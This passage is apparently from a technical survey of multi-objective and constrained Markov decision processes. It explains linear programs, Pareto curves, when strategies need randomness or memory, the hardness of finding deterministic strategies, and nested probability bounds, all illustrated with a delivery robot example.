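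Compared with "always long", the coin toss raises the on-time probability from 0.4 to 0.6 and uses all the permitted risk. Parker gives a similar result for a robot on a small grid, which must avoid a hazard with probability at least 0.7 and should visit a goal repeatedly. The best strategy moves east from the starting square with probability 0.3226 and south with probability 0.6774, and its probability of visiting the goal repeatedly is about 0.228. Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues (2019) prove in *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* that forbidding both randomness and memory would make such problems NP-complete, even with two objectives.

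When the risk must be strictly below λ, Etessami and colleagues add a variable z to the right-hand side of the bound and maximise z. A suitable strategy exists exactly when the maximum is positive. For the robot, the safety constraint becomes y(on time) + y(late) ≥ 0.9 + z. If the robot must also arrive on time with probability at least 0.6, the largest possible z is 0, so no strategy can meet that goal with a crash probability strictly below 0.1.

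### Removing states that cannot reach a target

Before writing the linear program, Etessami and colleagues remove every state from which no target is reachable. In the robot model, the only such state is the crash state. After its removal, the short route leads to "on time" with probability 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 is not assigned to any state.

To see why this matters, suppose that the crash state stayed in. Its only action, "stay", leads back to itself, so the balance constraint would be

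y(stay) = 0.2 · y(short) + y(stay)

This holds only if y(short) = 0, so the program would wrongly rule out the short route. This happens because a crashed robot takes the "stay" action infinitely often, and no finite number can represent that.

Researchers had already used similar linear programs for MDPs with discounting, in which each later step counts for less, so the discounted number of visits is always finite. Questions about whether something ever happens have no discounting, so they need this extra step.

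### The equivalence theorem

The linear program describes only memoryless strategies, because normalising gives one set of probabilities for each state. A strategy that remembers the past might conceivably do better. Etessami and colleagues prove that it cannot, as long as all targets are absorbing. After the removal step, and for positive bounds r₁ to rₖ, the following statements are equivalent:

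1. Some memoryless strategy, possibly randomised, reaches every Fᵢ with probability at least rᵢ.
2. The linear program has a solution that satisfies all the bounds.
3. Some strategy of any kind reaches every Fᵢ with probability at least rᵢ.

To turn a memoryless strategy into a solution, let y be the strategy's expected counts. The flow balances because the agent leaves each non-target state as often as it arrives or starts there. If the agent always has some chance of reaching a target, the probability that it is still travelling after n steps shrinks geometrically, so the counts are finite. If the strategy gets stuck somewhere, changing its choices there to give it a chance of reaching a target cannot lower the probability of reaching any target.

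Conversely, normalising a solution y gives a strategy whose expected counts satisfy the same balance equations. Among the states whose flow eventually reaches a target, these equations have only one solution, so the expected counts must equal y. A solution may also contain flow that cycles without reaching a target, but this adds nothing to the target probabilities.

It remains to show that memory does not help. The combinations of probabilities that memoryless strategies can achieve form a convex set, because linear constraints define it. Suppose a strategy with memory achieved a combination outside this set. A basic result in geometry then gives non-negative weights w₁ to wₖ for which that combination has a higher weighted sum than any memoryless strategy can achieve. But maximising a weighted sum is an ordinary single-reward problem, in which the agent receives wᵢ the first time it reaches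 Fᵢ and wants the highest expected total. Some deterministic memoryless strategy is always optimal for such a problem, which is a contradiction.

Remembering the light therefore cannot raise the robot's on-time probability above 0.6 without breaking the safety threshold. The next section covers requirements for which memory does matter.

Adding a second requirement does not make the problem fundamentally harder, because it is still a linear program. For requirements in LTL, the product includes one automaton per formula, but the worst-case running time grows in the same way as for a single formula.

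### Staying safe without ever finishing

The robot always reaches a final state, but other agents can stay safe by going on for ever. Suppose that the long route is closed and the junction has a "wait" action. The robot could keep its crash probability at 0.1 by tossing a coin once, then either taking the short route or waiting for ever. The linear program above can't represent this strategy because its expected number of waits is infinite. Even if we kept the crash state as a target and added the constraint y(crash) ≤ 0.1, all the flow entering the junction would have to leave by the short route. The crash probability would then be 0.2, so the program would find no strategy.

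Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues solve this in *Quantitative Multi-Objective Verification for Probabilistic Systems* by adding an artificial terminal state. Wherever the agent can stay for ever and satisfy a requirement, they add an action that leads to this state. Taking the action represents the agent's decision to stay where it is permanently. In the example, the program can now send half the flow along the short route and half to the terminal state, so it finds the strategy.

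### Adding costs and rewards

The same variables can express expected costs and rewards. If taking action a in state s costs ρ(s, a), the expected total cost is the sum of ρ(s, a) · y(s, a) over all states and actions. Forejt and colleagues can therefore combine bounds on probabilities with bounds on energy, time or lost messages in one linear program.

The running example is a machine that must complete two jobs. The fast method takes 1 unit of time and 20 units of energy, but fails with probability 0.1, in which case the machine has to try again. The slow method takes 3 units of time and 10 units of energy, and never fails. The aim is to minimise the expected time while keeping the expected energy at or below 30.

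In the optimal solution, the machine attempts the first job an average of 10/11 times by the fast method and 2/11 times by the slow method. These add up to more than 1 because the machine may attempt the job more than once. Dividing each by their sum gives a probability of 5/6 for choosing the fast method and 1/6 for the slow one. The machine always does the second job slowly. The expected time is 49/11, or about 4.45 units. With an energy limit of 20, the machine would have to do both jobs slowly, which takes 6 units.

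When a probability bound allows a small chance of breaking a safety rule, a strategy can use that chance to earn an infinite expected reward. For example, if a robot could break its safety rule and then collect rewards forever, doing so with a probability of one in a billion would keep it well within any normal threshold, yet its expected reward would be infinite. Forejt and colleagues exclude such queries because the results would be misleading, and they give an algorithm that detects them.

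### The Pareto curve

A designer may not know in advance how much risk is worth accepting. The Pareto curve shows the options, which are the achievable combinations of probabilities where no probability can be raised without lowering another.

Etessami and colleagues illustrate this with an MDP that has two targets, P₁ and P₂, and a single choice between three actions:

| Action | Probability of reaching P₁ | Probability of reaching P₂ |
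|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.6 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0 | 0.8 |
| a₃ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agent can achieve any weighted average of these three points by choosing at random. The Pareto curve consists of two line segments, one from (0.6, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) and one from there to (0, 0.8). Tossing a fair coin between a₂ and a₃ gives (0.25, 0.65), which is on the curve, but tossing one between a₁ and a₂ gives (0.3, 0.4), which is not, because a₃ is better for both targets.

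The robot's Pareto curve is a straight line from "always long" to "always short". With "always long", the probability of avoiding a crash is 1.0 and the probability of being on time is 0.4. With "always short", both probabilities are 0.8. Each percentage point of crash risk adds two percentage points to the on-time probability, up to a crash risk of 20%. If the crash probability can be at most 0.05, the robot can achieve an on-time probability of 0.5.

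Larger models can have far more complicated curves. Etessami and colleagues construct a family of MDPs with n states and two targets whose Pareto curves have n^Ω(log n) corners, which grows faster than any polynomial in n. They start from a known result about route planning: when each road has two costs, such as time and money, a network can have a huge number of routes that are each optimal for some weighting of the two. In the corresponding MDP, each road gives the agent a small chance of reaching each target, and a lower cost means a higher chance. Every corner of the route-planning curve then becomes a corner of the MDP's curve.

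No algorithm can list that many corners in polynomial time, but Etessami and colleagues show how to compute an ε-approximate Pareto curve in time polynomial in the size of the MDP and in 1/ε. This curve is a set of achievable points that contains, for every achievable point r, a point t with r ≤ (1 + ε) · t in each coordinate.

The error in this definition is relative to the probability of staying safe, which can be a problem when the allowed crash probability is very small. If some strategy avoids a crash with probability 0.999, an approximation with ε = 0.01 might offer only 0.989, which raises the crash probability from 0.001 to 0.011. For a single fixed threshold, the designer can avoid this error by solving the linear program exactly.

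### Approximating the curve with weighted sums

Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2012), in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking*, replace the large linear program with a series of simpler problems. Each one gives the objectives fixed weights and maximises the weighted sum by value iteration. The result is a deterministic strategy and a point on the edge of the achievable region. This point provides two kinds of information:

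- Every weighted average of the points found so far is achievable, and so is anything worse.
- Any combination with a higher weighted sum than the maximum is unachievable.

The algorithm stops when one of these facts answers the query. Otherwise it chooses new weights that give the requested combination a higher score than any point found so far.

Suppose the robot must avoid a crash with probability 0.9 and be on time with probability 0.6. The first value in each pair below refers to avoiding a crash and the second to being on time.

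| Weights | Score of "always short" | Score of "always long" | Score of the request | Point found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | (0.8, 0.8) |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.84 | (1.0, 0.4) |

The request is still undecided after the first step. After the second, it lies exactly halfway between the two points, so it is achievable. The final strategy tosses a coin once at the start to choose between "always short" and "always long", which gives the same probabilities as tossing the coin at the junction.

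If the request were (0.9, 0.65) instead, the algorithm would take a third step. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, both routes score 0.8, but the request scores about 0.817. No strategy can reach that score, so none can meet the request.

To draw the whole curve for two objectives, the algorithm first maximises each objective alone. It then repeatedly finds the largest gaps between what it has shown to be achievable and what it has ruled out, and chooses weights to narrow them. It stops when every gap is small enough.

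The number of steps is exponential in the worst case, but in the experiments by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker, numerical queries needed two to eight steps, and full curves needed at most 11 for two objectives and 61 for three. On a consensus protocol with 61,017 states, the method took 0.87 seconds, compared with 144 seconds for the linear program. The linear program ran out of memory on the next larger version, which had 181,129 states. The method solved a scheduling model with about 2.5 million states in just over an hour. Value iteration also makes it practical to put a step limit on a requirement.

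This speed comes with less certainty, because the implementation uses ordinary value iteration, whose stopping rule is unreliable. It could therefore place a combination close to the curve on the wrong side.

### Constrained MDPs

Operations researchers developed a closely related model. In *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, first published in 1999, Altman (2021) studies MDPs in which the agent minimises one expected cost while keeping other expected costs within bounds. The main tool is again a linear program over how often the agent takes each action in each state, known in this literature as the occupation measure.

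Constrained MDPs are popular in research on learning agents, which a later section covers. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists a bound on expected cumulative cost among the most common ways to define safety. It explains that this cost has the same mathematical form as the reward, so existing theory and algorithms also apply to it.

An expected-cost bound can express a probability threshold exactly. The designer assigns an undiscounted cost of 1 when a run first enters a bad state and 0 at every other step. The total cost of a run is then 1 if it ever reaches a bad state and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost equals the probability of reaching one. For the robot, the expected cost and this probability both equal 0.2 times the probability of taking the short route.

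If the agent can leave a bad state and return to it, the model has to record whether the agent has been there before, so that only the first visit counts. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker include this record in the MDP's states.

Under other ways of charging costs, the same numerical bound can mean something quite different. The table shows what happens to the robot if its expected cost may be at most 0.1 and it maximises its on-time probability:

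| Cost of a crash | Probability of taking the short route | Crash probability | On-time probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, charged once | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 1 per step for five steps | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| 1, charged once, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step | 0.686 | 0.137 | 0.674 |

In the second row, a crash costs 5 in total, so the bound is stricter than the intended threshold. More generally, if each bad event costs 1, the expected cost is at least as high as the probability that at least one bad event occurs. Bounding the expected cost by λ therefore guarantees a risk of at most λ, but it may exclude acceptable strategies. For example, an expected cost of 0.1 can come from a 10% chance of one collision or a 1% chance of ten. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) also note in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a suitable cost constraint can imply a probability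 constraint, but the two are not equivalent.

Discounting has the opposite effect. The robot can crash only on its third step, so a discount factor of 0.9 reduces the cost of a crash to 0.9³ = 0.729. The bound then permits a crash probability of 0.137, which is above the threshold. The cost of a crash after 50 steps would be only about 0.005, so even an agent certain to crash would satisfy the bound.

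*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves that if the agent is penalized once, on entering an unsafe region that it can't leave, a bound on the expected discounted penalty limits a weighted average of the probabilities of having become unsafe by each time step, with less weight on later steps. This average equals the probability of becoming unsafe before a random deadline. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, the deadline arrives after each step with probability 0.1. Such a bound makes sense for an agent whose mission could end at any moment, but it gives little protection against accidents that typically happen late.

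Averaging over time can also hide risk. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces the requirement that a whole run be safe with a bound on the probability of being in a safe state, averaged over the steps. According to the paper, this condition is necessary but not sufficient for safety. If every run lasts ten steps and spends exactly one of them in an unsafe state, the average probability of being safe is 0.9, but no run is safe from start to finish.

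## When does a strategy need randomness or memory?

The delivery robot can arrive on time with probability 0.6 while keeping its crash probability at the threshold of 0.1 in two ways. It can choose its route by tossing a fair coin at the junction, which requires randomness but no memory, or it can remember which light it saw and take the short route after light A and the long route after light B, which requires no randomness. Without randomness or memory, the robot must either always take the short route, which exceeds the crash threshold, or always take the long route, which lowers its probability of arriving on time to 0.4.

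Memory does less well than the coin when the threshold drops to 0.05. The table gives the best on-time probability for each kind of strategy:

| Kind of strategy | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, memoryless | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Randomised, memoryless | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Deterministic, remembers the light | 0.6 | 0.4 |

With λ = 0.05, the robot may take the short route with probability at most 1/4, and it can achieve exactly 1/4 by flipping a weighted coin. A robot that relies on the light can take the short route only with probability 0, 1/2 or 1, and of these only 0 is within the 1/4 limit.

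### How far can memory replace a coin?

Memory works at λ = 0.1 because the light acts as a fair coin tossed by the environment. A deterministic strategy makes no random choices, so it can only use chance events that have already happened, and memory would not help if there were no lights. If the robot passed a second, independent light, it could take the short route after one of the four possible pairs, and its on-time probability would be 0.5 again. With n lights, it can take the short route with any probability that is a multiple of 1/2ⁿ. A threshold of 0.06 requires a probability of 3/10, which is not a multiple of 1/2ⁿ for any n, so the robot would come close but always leave some of its allowance unused.

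Repeated attempts can also supply the randomness a strategy needs. In an example from Delgrange and colleagues, each attempt to reach one target fails with probability 1/2 and leaves the agent where it was. To reach a second target with probability 1/2ᵏ, the agent can try for the first target up to k times and switch if every attempt fails. The strategy doesn't have to randomize, but it has to count attempts, and the count grows as the required probability shrinks. Ten attempts give a probability of about one in a thousand, and twenty give about one in a million.

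Randomness in the environment can remove the need for randomness in the strategy. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) studies models with continuous states. If the starting state and every transition are "atomless", meaning that no single outcome has positive probability, then a deterministic memoryless strategy is optimal under some technical assumptions. Suppose that the robot's state at the junction included a wind reading that was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and unrelated to the danger. The robot could take the short route whenever the reading was below 1/4, which would give an on-time probability of 0.5 at λ = 0.05 without a coin flip or memory.

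### Why a coin helps only with several requirements

A randomised strategy is in effect a lottery over deterministic ones, so its probability of success is a weighted average of theirs and cannot exceed the highest of them. When there is only one probability to maximise, some deterministic strategy is therefore at least as good as any lottery. This holds for a single threshold on the probability of reaching a bad state or of satisfying an LTL formula. With an LTL formula, the strategy may still need the automaton's memory, as it did for the robot's urgent deliveries.

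With two thresholds, an average can succeed where each of its parts fails, as the coin toss between the robot's two routes does.

Main and Randour (2025), in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, prove that agents need little randomness for this. If there are d objectives, and each has a finite expected value under every strategy, the agent can obtain any achievable combination of expected values by randomly choosing one of at most d + 1 deterministic strategies at the start and following it throughout the run. With two objectives, the robot needs at most three strategies, and two are enough. If some expected values can be infinite but all are well defined, such a choice can still get arbitrarily close to any achievable combination.

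Suppose a commuter during a train strike wants a chance above 90% of getting to work within 40 minutes and an average travel time below 27 minutes. The commuter can keep waiting for a train, cycle, or try the train a few times before cycling. No deterministic strategy meets both goals, but choosing randomly between "always take the train" and "try the train twice, then cycle" does.

Randomness is also unnecessary when the designer ranks the objectives strictly, so that the second matters only for breaking ties in the first. Main and Randour show that, for any randomised strategy, some deterministic strategy is then at least as good. A robot that had to minimise its crash probability first and consider punctuality second would always take the long route. Randomising between routes is useful only because a threshold allows the robot some risk of crashing.

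The two common ways to randomise are to hold the lottery at the start or to toss a new coin at each decision. They are equally powerful if memory is unlimited (Kuhn's theorem), but Randour (2025), in *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder*, explains that this equivalence does not hold for finite memory. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step forever produces behaviour that no lottery over finitely many deterministic strategies can reproduce. Designers who care only about expected values and probabilities can usually ignore the difference, because the lottery over d + 1 strategies gives them every achievable combination.

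### Targets that the agent can pass through

Randomised memoryless strategies are enough for several thresholds when a run stays in the first target it reaches, by the equivalence theorem in the previous section. If the agent can continue to other targets, its best choice may depend on which ones it has already visited.

Delgrange and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can go to either of two targets. It gets back from the first with probability 0.8, and it stays at the second once it arrives. If it visits the first target once and then heads for the second, it reaches the first with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.8. No memoryless strategy can match this, because a memoryless agent that is certain to reach the first target must choose it every time and so never reaches the second.

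Randomization alone doesn't fix the memoryless strategy. If the agent tosses a fair coin at every decision, it reaches the first target with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.5 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.83. An agent with memory can toss the coin once and, if it visits the first target, go straight to the second, which raises the second probability to 0.9 and keeps the first at 0.5.

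With k targets, the agent may have to record which of them it has reached, and there are 2ᵏ possible records, or 1,024 for ten targets. Delgrange and colleagues note that, for such objectives, this exponential amount of memory is always enough for general strategies and is necessary in the worst case.

An agent may need both randomness and memory to meet goals that it must achieve repeatedly, even if any positive probability of success is enough. Etessami and colleagues give an MDP in which the agent comes to a state labelled P₁ and chooses between two actions. Action a leads back to P₁, and action b leads to a state labelled P₂, from which the agent can never return to P₁. The agent must have a positive probability of visiting P₁ infinitely often and a positive probability of visiting P₂ infinitely often.

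- A deterministic strategy either chooses a for ever or chooses b at some point, so it achieves only one of the goals.
- A memoryless strategy that gives b any positive probability will choose it sooner or later with probability one, so the agent stops visiting P₁. If b has probability zero, the agent never gets to P₂.
- A strategy with both can toss a fair coin on the first visit to P₁ and, if it chooses a then, choose a on every later visit. Each goal then has probability 1/2.

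One bit of memory is enough here, to record that the toss has happened. Etessami and colleagues also show that if any strategy meets a set of probability thresholds on LTL formulas, then some randomised strategy with finite memory meets them too.

In other cases, randomness can replace memory. Randour describes an agent that must visit two places infinitely often and can always go from either to the other. A deterministic strategy needs one bit of memory to alternate between them. A memoryless agent can choose at random each time and visit both infinitely often with probability one. This guarantee is slightly weaker, since a run that always goes to the same place is possible in principle, and there is no limit on how long the agent may go without visiting one of the places.

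Randomness cannot replace memory when a single unlucky streak is enough to violate the requirement. *Strategy Synthesis for Multi-Dimensional Quantitative Objectives* (Chatterjee, Randour and Raskin, 2012) shows that randomness does not help with energy objectives, which require a running total never to fall below zero. Consider a vehicle that gains one unit of charge per step at its base and needs 50 units for a trip. If it leaves after a random number of steps, it will sometimes have too little charge, so it has to keep count.

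An agent may even need infinite memory and randomness together if it must meet some requirements on every run and others only with positive probability or with probability one, as Berthon, Guha and Raskin (2020) show in *Mixing Probabilistic and non-Probabilistic Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*. If no requirement has to hold on every run, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a strategy exists that meets them all.

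### Discounted rewards with an undiscounted risk

When the reward and the cost in a constrained MDP share one discount factor, some memoryless strategy is optimal, as long as the constraint can be satisfied. Researchers who want a hard limit on risk often discount the reward but not the risk. In that case, a memoryless strategy may be clearly worse than one with memory.

Suppose the robot keeps making deliveries until it crashes. Each on-time delivery earns a reward of 1, and each delivery counts half as much as the one before. The probability of ever crashing must be at most 0.1. A memoryless strategy that takes the short route with any positive probability q crashes with probability 0.2 × q on each delivery, so it eventually crashes with probability 1. The only permitted memoryless strategy is "always long", which earns 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + … = 0.8.

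A robot that remembers whether it has made its first delivery can do better by tossing a fair coin at the junction on that delivery and taking the long route on all later ones. Its total crash probability is 0.1, and it earns 0.6 on the first delivery. With probability 0.9 it survives to earn the rest, so the expected total is 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.96. Taking the risk early is better because a crash uses up the same share of the allowance whenever it happens, while the reward for being on time is smaller for later deliveries.

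Hamel-De le Court and colleagues allow strategies with memory in their shields for this reason. *ProSh* (2025), which builds shields for agents that start without a model of their environment, gives the same reason and adds that practical implementations often discount costs less than rewards. Even with randomisation, the loss from having no memory is not always negligible. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* shows that when the objective adds up rewards with different discount factors, even a finite model may have no memoryless strategy within some fixed distance of the best value.

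A strategy may need the extra memory only for a limited time. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* proves that if every reward and cost has a discount factor, and some strategy meets the constraints, there is an optimal strategy that becomes deterministic and memoryless after a certain step. Before that step, the strategy depends on the current state and the time, and it may randomise. Randomisation adds at most as many actions as there are constraints. The robot example has one constraint, and its strategy fits this pattern, with one coin toss between two routes and a fixed rule from the second delivery on.

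### When the limit applies after every history

The coin toss and the rule about the lights give the robot the same overall crash probability. With the coin toss, that probability is 0.1 after either light, whereas the rule makes it 0.2 after light A and 0 after light B. A designer who wants the threshold to hold whatever has happened so far would accept the coin toss but not the rule.

In *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Gan and Mandal (2026) study the requirement that, after every history that can occur, the expected discounted future cost must stay below a limit that depends on the current state. They are concerned that an ordinary constraint lets low costs early in a run, or in other runs, offset dangerous situations later.

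These limits can make memory necessary. To adapt their example to the robot, suppose that the permitted crash probability is 0.2 after light A and at the junction, but 0 after light B. If a memoryless strategy takes the short route with any positive probability, it does so after light B too, which the limit forbids, so randomizing does not help. The strategy must always take the long route, and the robot is on time with probability 0.4. A robot that remembers the light can take the short route after light A, which raises its probability of being on time to 0.6.

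Gan and Mandal prove that finding even an approximately optimal memoryless strategy is NP-hard for these problems, including when small violations are acceptable. If the strategy may depend on the history, their algorithm finds a nearly optimal one in polynomial time. This is surprising because the number of histories can grow exponentially with the length of the run, so the algorithm cannot list a separate choice for each.

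The algorithm avoids this difficulty by compressing the history into two numbers, the expected reward and the expected cost that the strategy still has to deliver. It must first approximate which pairs of these numbers are achievable from each state. In each state, it uses the current pair to choose probabilities for the next action and a new pair for each possible next state. The agent acts, observes the next state and continues with the pair for that state. The resulting strategy earns within ε of the best possible reward and exceeds each limit by at most δ.

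### Reasons to refuse randomness

Even where randomisation improves performance, a designer may not want it. Delgrange and colleagues give three reasons. Randomised behaviour is hard to reproduce, which makes debugging harder. Doctors often dislike choosing a treatment at random. When the strategy describes the design of a product, the manufacturer wants every item to have the same design. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, adds the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random, and argues that agents can coordinate more easily when each is predictable.

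The objection about debugging is the easiest to answer. If the agent draws a deterministic strategy at the start and records the result, engineers know exactly which rule it was following. The record doesn't help the patient or the manufacturer, and it also reveals a safety problem. Once the robot's coin has come up "short", anyone who reads the record knows that this delivery has a crash probability of 0.2. The robot meets the threshold of 0.1 only when the probability is averaged over the coin toss. The rule about the lights has the same weakness, so ruling out randomness doesn't remove it.

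### Why deterministic strategies are hard to find

Forbidding randomness makes the search much harder. Delgrange and colleagues prove that deciding whether a deterministic memoryless strategy can meet a set of thresholds is NP-complete, even with only two thresholds. A fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Their proof uses subset sum, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of the whole numbers a₁, …, aₙ add up to exactly z.

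Let A be the sum of all the numbers. The proof turns them into an MDP as follows:

1. The initial state has one action, which leads to state sᵢ with probability aᵢ / A.
2. Each state sᵢ has two actions. "Yes" leads to the target g₁ and "no" leads to the target g₂. Both targets are absorbing.
3. The agent must reach g₁ with probability at least z / A and g₂ with probability at least 1 − z / A.

Every run ends in one of the two targets, so their probabilities add up to 1, and neither can exceed its bound if both thresholds are met. A deterministic strategy chooses "yes" in some of the states and reaches g₁ with probability equal to the sum of those states' numbers divided by A, so it meets both thresholds exactly when that sum is z.

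Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 6, with A = 14. For z = 8, the agent can choose "yes" in the states for 3 and 5. For z = 7, no selection adds up to 7, so no deterministic strategy meets the thresholds. A randomised agent can toss a fair coin in every state and reach each target with probability 1/2.

This shows that the problem is at least as hard as subset sum. It is in NP because a computer can check a proposed strategy in polynomial time by calculating its probability for each target. Memory would not help in the constructed MDP, since only one history leads to each state sᵢ. Finding a deterministic strategy with memory is therefore also NP-hard. The robot would face the same problem if it could see many lights with different probabilities and had to choose which ones to take the short route after.

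General strategies, which may use both randomness and memory, are easier to find. For any fixed number of objectives, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether some strategy achieves them. If the number of objectives may grow, the problem is PSPACE-hard and the known algorithms take exponential time. In practice, where there are typically two or three objectives and a large model, the problem becomes hard when strategies may not use randomness.

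### Searching with whole-number variables

In the models that Delgrange and colleagues tested, the number of deterministic memoryless strategies was often above 10¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰. To avoid trying them one by one, they write the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solving such programs is NP-complete, but existing software handles many large ones well.

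One version builds on the linear program in the previous section, where y(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s. It adds a variable b(s, a), which is 1 if the strategy chooses a in s and 0 otherwise:

- Σₐ b(s, a) = 1 in every state, so the strategy chooses exactly one action.
- y(s, a) ≤ V(s) · b(s, a), where V(s) is an upper limit on the expected number of visits to s. An action that the strategy does not choose therefore has y(s, a) = 0.

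For the robot, V(junction) = 1. The ordinary linear program set y(short) and y(long) to 1/2 each. Now one must be 0 and the other 1. Since "short" breaks the safety constraint, the solver returns "long", with an on-time probability of 0.4.

This version works for objectives that add up rewards over the whole run, and designers can often rewrite other objectives in that form. The more general version uses a separate variable xⱼ(s) for each objective j to bound the strategy's value from state s. For an objective to maximise, the constraints keep xⱼ(s) at or below the value of the chosen action, and the solver checks whether the value at the initial state is high enough.

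Loops cause the same problem here as in the Bellman equation, because the solver could assign any probability of success to a strategy that stays in a loop forever. Delgrange and colleagues add more integer variables to mark states where the agent is trapped, and they set the value of marked states to 0. Further constraints, again based on expected visits, ensure that the solver marks at least one state in every trap.

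They implemented both versions in Storm, with Gurobi as the solver, and used them to approximate Pareto curves for 13 benchmarks from scheduling, planning and network protocols. Each run had two hours. For the smaller instance of each benchmark, Storm finished 12 of the 13 when the error could be 1% of each objective's range, and 10 when it could be only 0.1%. These are some of the results at the coarser precision:

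| Benchmark | Objectives | States | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team formation | 2 | 1,847 | 2 |
| Team formation | 3 | 1,847 | 165 |
| Job scheduling | 3 | 117 | 2,042 |
| Planetary rover | 2 | about 20,000 | 110 |
| Unmanned aircraft | 2 | about 200,000 | 400 |
| Mutual exclusion | 3 | 1,795 | did not finish |

The number of states predicts running time poorly. Adding a third objective made the team formation model about 80 times slower, and a scheduling model with 117 states took longer than an aircraft model with 200,000. The version based on expected visits was faster on almost every benchmark.

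Gurobi can make rounding errors, so Storm rechecked each strategy with exact arithmetic. This confirms that each strategy achieves its claimed values, but Gurobi may still have missed a better one.

The same method can search for deterministic strategies with limited memory. The designer picks the number of memory states, K, and the program builds the product of the MDP and these K states. At each step, the agent chooses an action and its next memory state together. A deterministic memoryless strategy in this product is a deterministic strategy with K memory states in the original model.

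In one benchmark, switching just once between two memory states noticeably improved the results. This worked better than remembering which targets the agent had reached, although that would be the ideal memory for an agent that can randomize. An agent that can't randomize also needs memory to imitate random choices.

### Nearly optimal deterministic strategies

The hardness result concerns exact answers. Subset sum becomes much easier if the total only has to be close to z, and something similar is true of finding deterministic strategies. For constrained MDPs with a fixed number of steps, McMahan gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a nearly optimal deterministic strategy, which may use memory. According to the paper, whether this was possible had been an open question for nearly 25 years.

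McMahan's algorithm minimises the cost of achieving a given reward, rather than maximising reward within a cost limit. It adds a demand to each state, which is the reward the agent still has to earn from there. When the agent chooses an action, it also sets a demand for each state it might reach next. The average of these demands, plus any immediate reward, must be at least the current demand.

To be on time with probability 0.6, the robot starts with a demand of 0.6. It can set a demand of 0.8 after light A and 0.4 after light B, because 1/2 × 0.8 + 1/2 × 0.4 = 0.6. At the junction, only the short route meets a demand of 0.8, while the long route meets a demand of 0.4 with a lower crash probability. The total crash probability is 0.1. The robot's current demand tells it which light it saw, so nobody had to specify in advance that the light was worth remembering.

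Finding the exact best demands can be as hard as solving the knapsack problem, which is closely related to subset sum. The algorithm therefore rounds the demands, which slightly reduces the reward but keeps the cost within its limit.

A limit on expected cost can express a threshold on the probability of reaching bad states if only the first visit to a bad state adds cost, so McMahan's method covers the robot. The method does not cover limits on the probability that a run's total cost exceeds a budget, such as the probability that a car uses more fuel than its tank holds. Under these limits, even finding a deterministic strategy that meets the limit is NP-hard, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee a good approximation unless P = NP.

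### What makes a strategy simple?

Engineers usually prefer simple strategies because they are easier to explain, check and build. Researchers tend to judge how simple a strategy is by whether it uses randomness and how many memory states it has. Randour argues that this measure depends too much on one way of writing strategies down, as a machine with a list of memory states and a table of what to do in each.

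A strategy that charges the vehicle for 50 steps before a trip needs about 50 memory states, and one that charges it for a million steps needs about a million. An engineer would implement either with one counter and would hardly call the second more complicated.

A memoryless strategy can also be complex. Suppose a robot has to reach the centre of a grid that extends 100 squares in each direction. The table of actions has 201 × 201 = 40,401 entries, and an arbitrary table of that size would be very hard to check by hand. But a few tests on the robot's coordinates, such as "if you are left of the centre, go right", describe a good strategy for a grid of any size. Researchers have started to represent strategies as decision trees built from such tests, as programs, and as neural networks, which perform well but are difficult to interpret. Randour points out that no general theory of simplicity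 yet applies to all these representations.

By the usual measure, the requirements in this section call for the following in the worst case:

| Requirement | Is randomness needed? | Is memory needed if the agent can randomise? |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold on reaching a bad state | No | No |
| One threshold on an LTL formula | No | Yes, the state of the automaton |
| Several thresholds on absorbing targets | Yes | No |
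| Several thresholds on targets that the agent can pass through | Yes | Yes, up to 2ᵏ records for k targets |
| A discounted reward with an undiscounted limit on risk | Yes | Yes, because there may be no memoryless optimum |
| A limit on expected cost after every history | Yes | Yes, but two numbers can summarise the history |

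## Can a strategy be found when thresholds are nested?

As the previous section showed, a threshold on the robot's risk at the depot does not limit its risk at later moments. A designer may therefore want a bound that must hold again later. For example, whenever the robot is at the junction, its risk of crashing must be at most 0.1. In PCTL, this requirement has one probability bound inside another:

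P≥1 [G (junction → P≤0.1 [F crash])]

The inner bound applies to the run from the junction onward. The outer bound requires that, with probability one, the inner bound holds every time the robot is at the junction. A strategy therefore fails if any history that can occur brings the robot there with a risk above 0.1.

| Strategy | Risk at the depot | Risk at the junction after light A | Risk at the junction after light B | Probability that the inner bound always holds |
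|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always long | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fair coin at the junction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Short after A, long after B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always short | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The coin toss meets the nested requirement, but the rule about the lights does not. If the outer bound were 0.5 instead of 1, the rule about the lights would also meet the requirement, because half of all runs go past light B.

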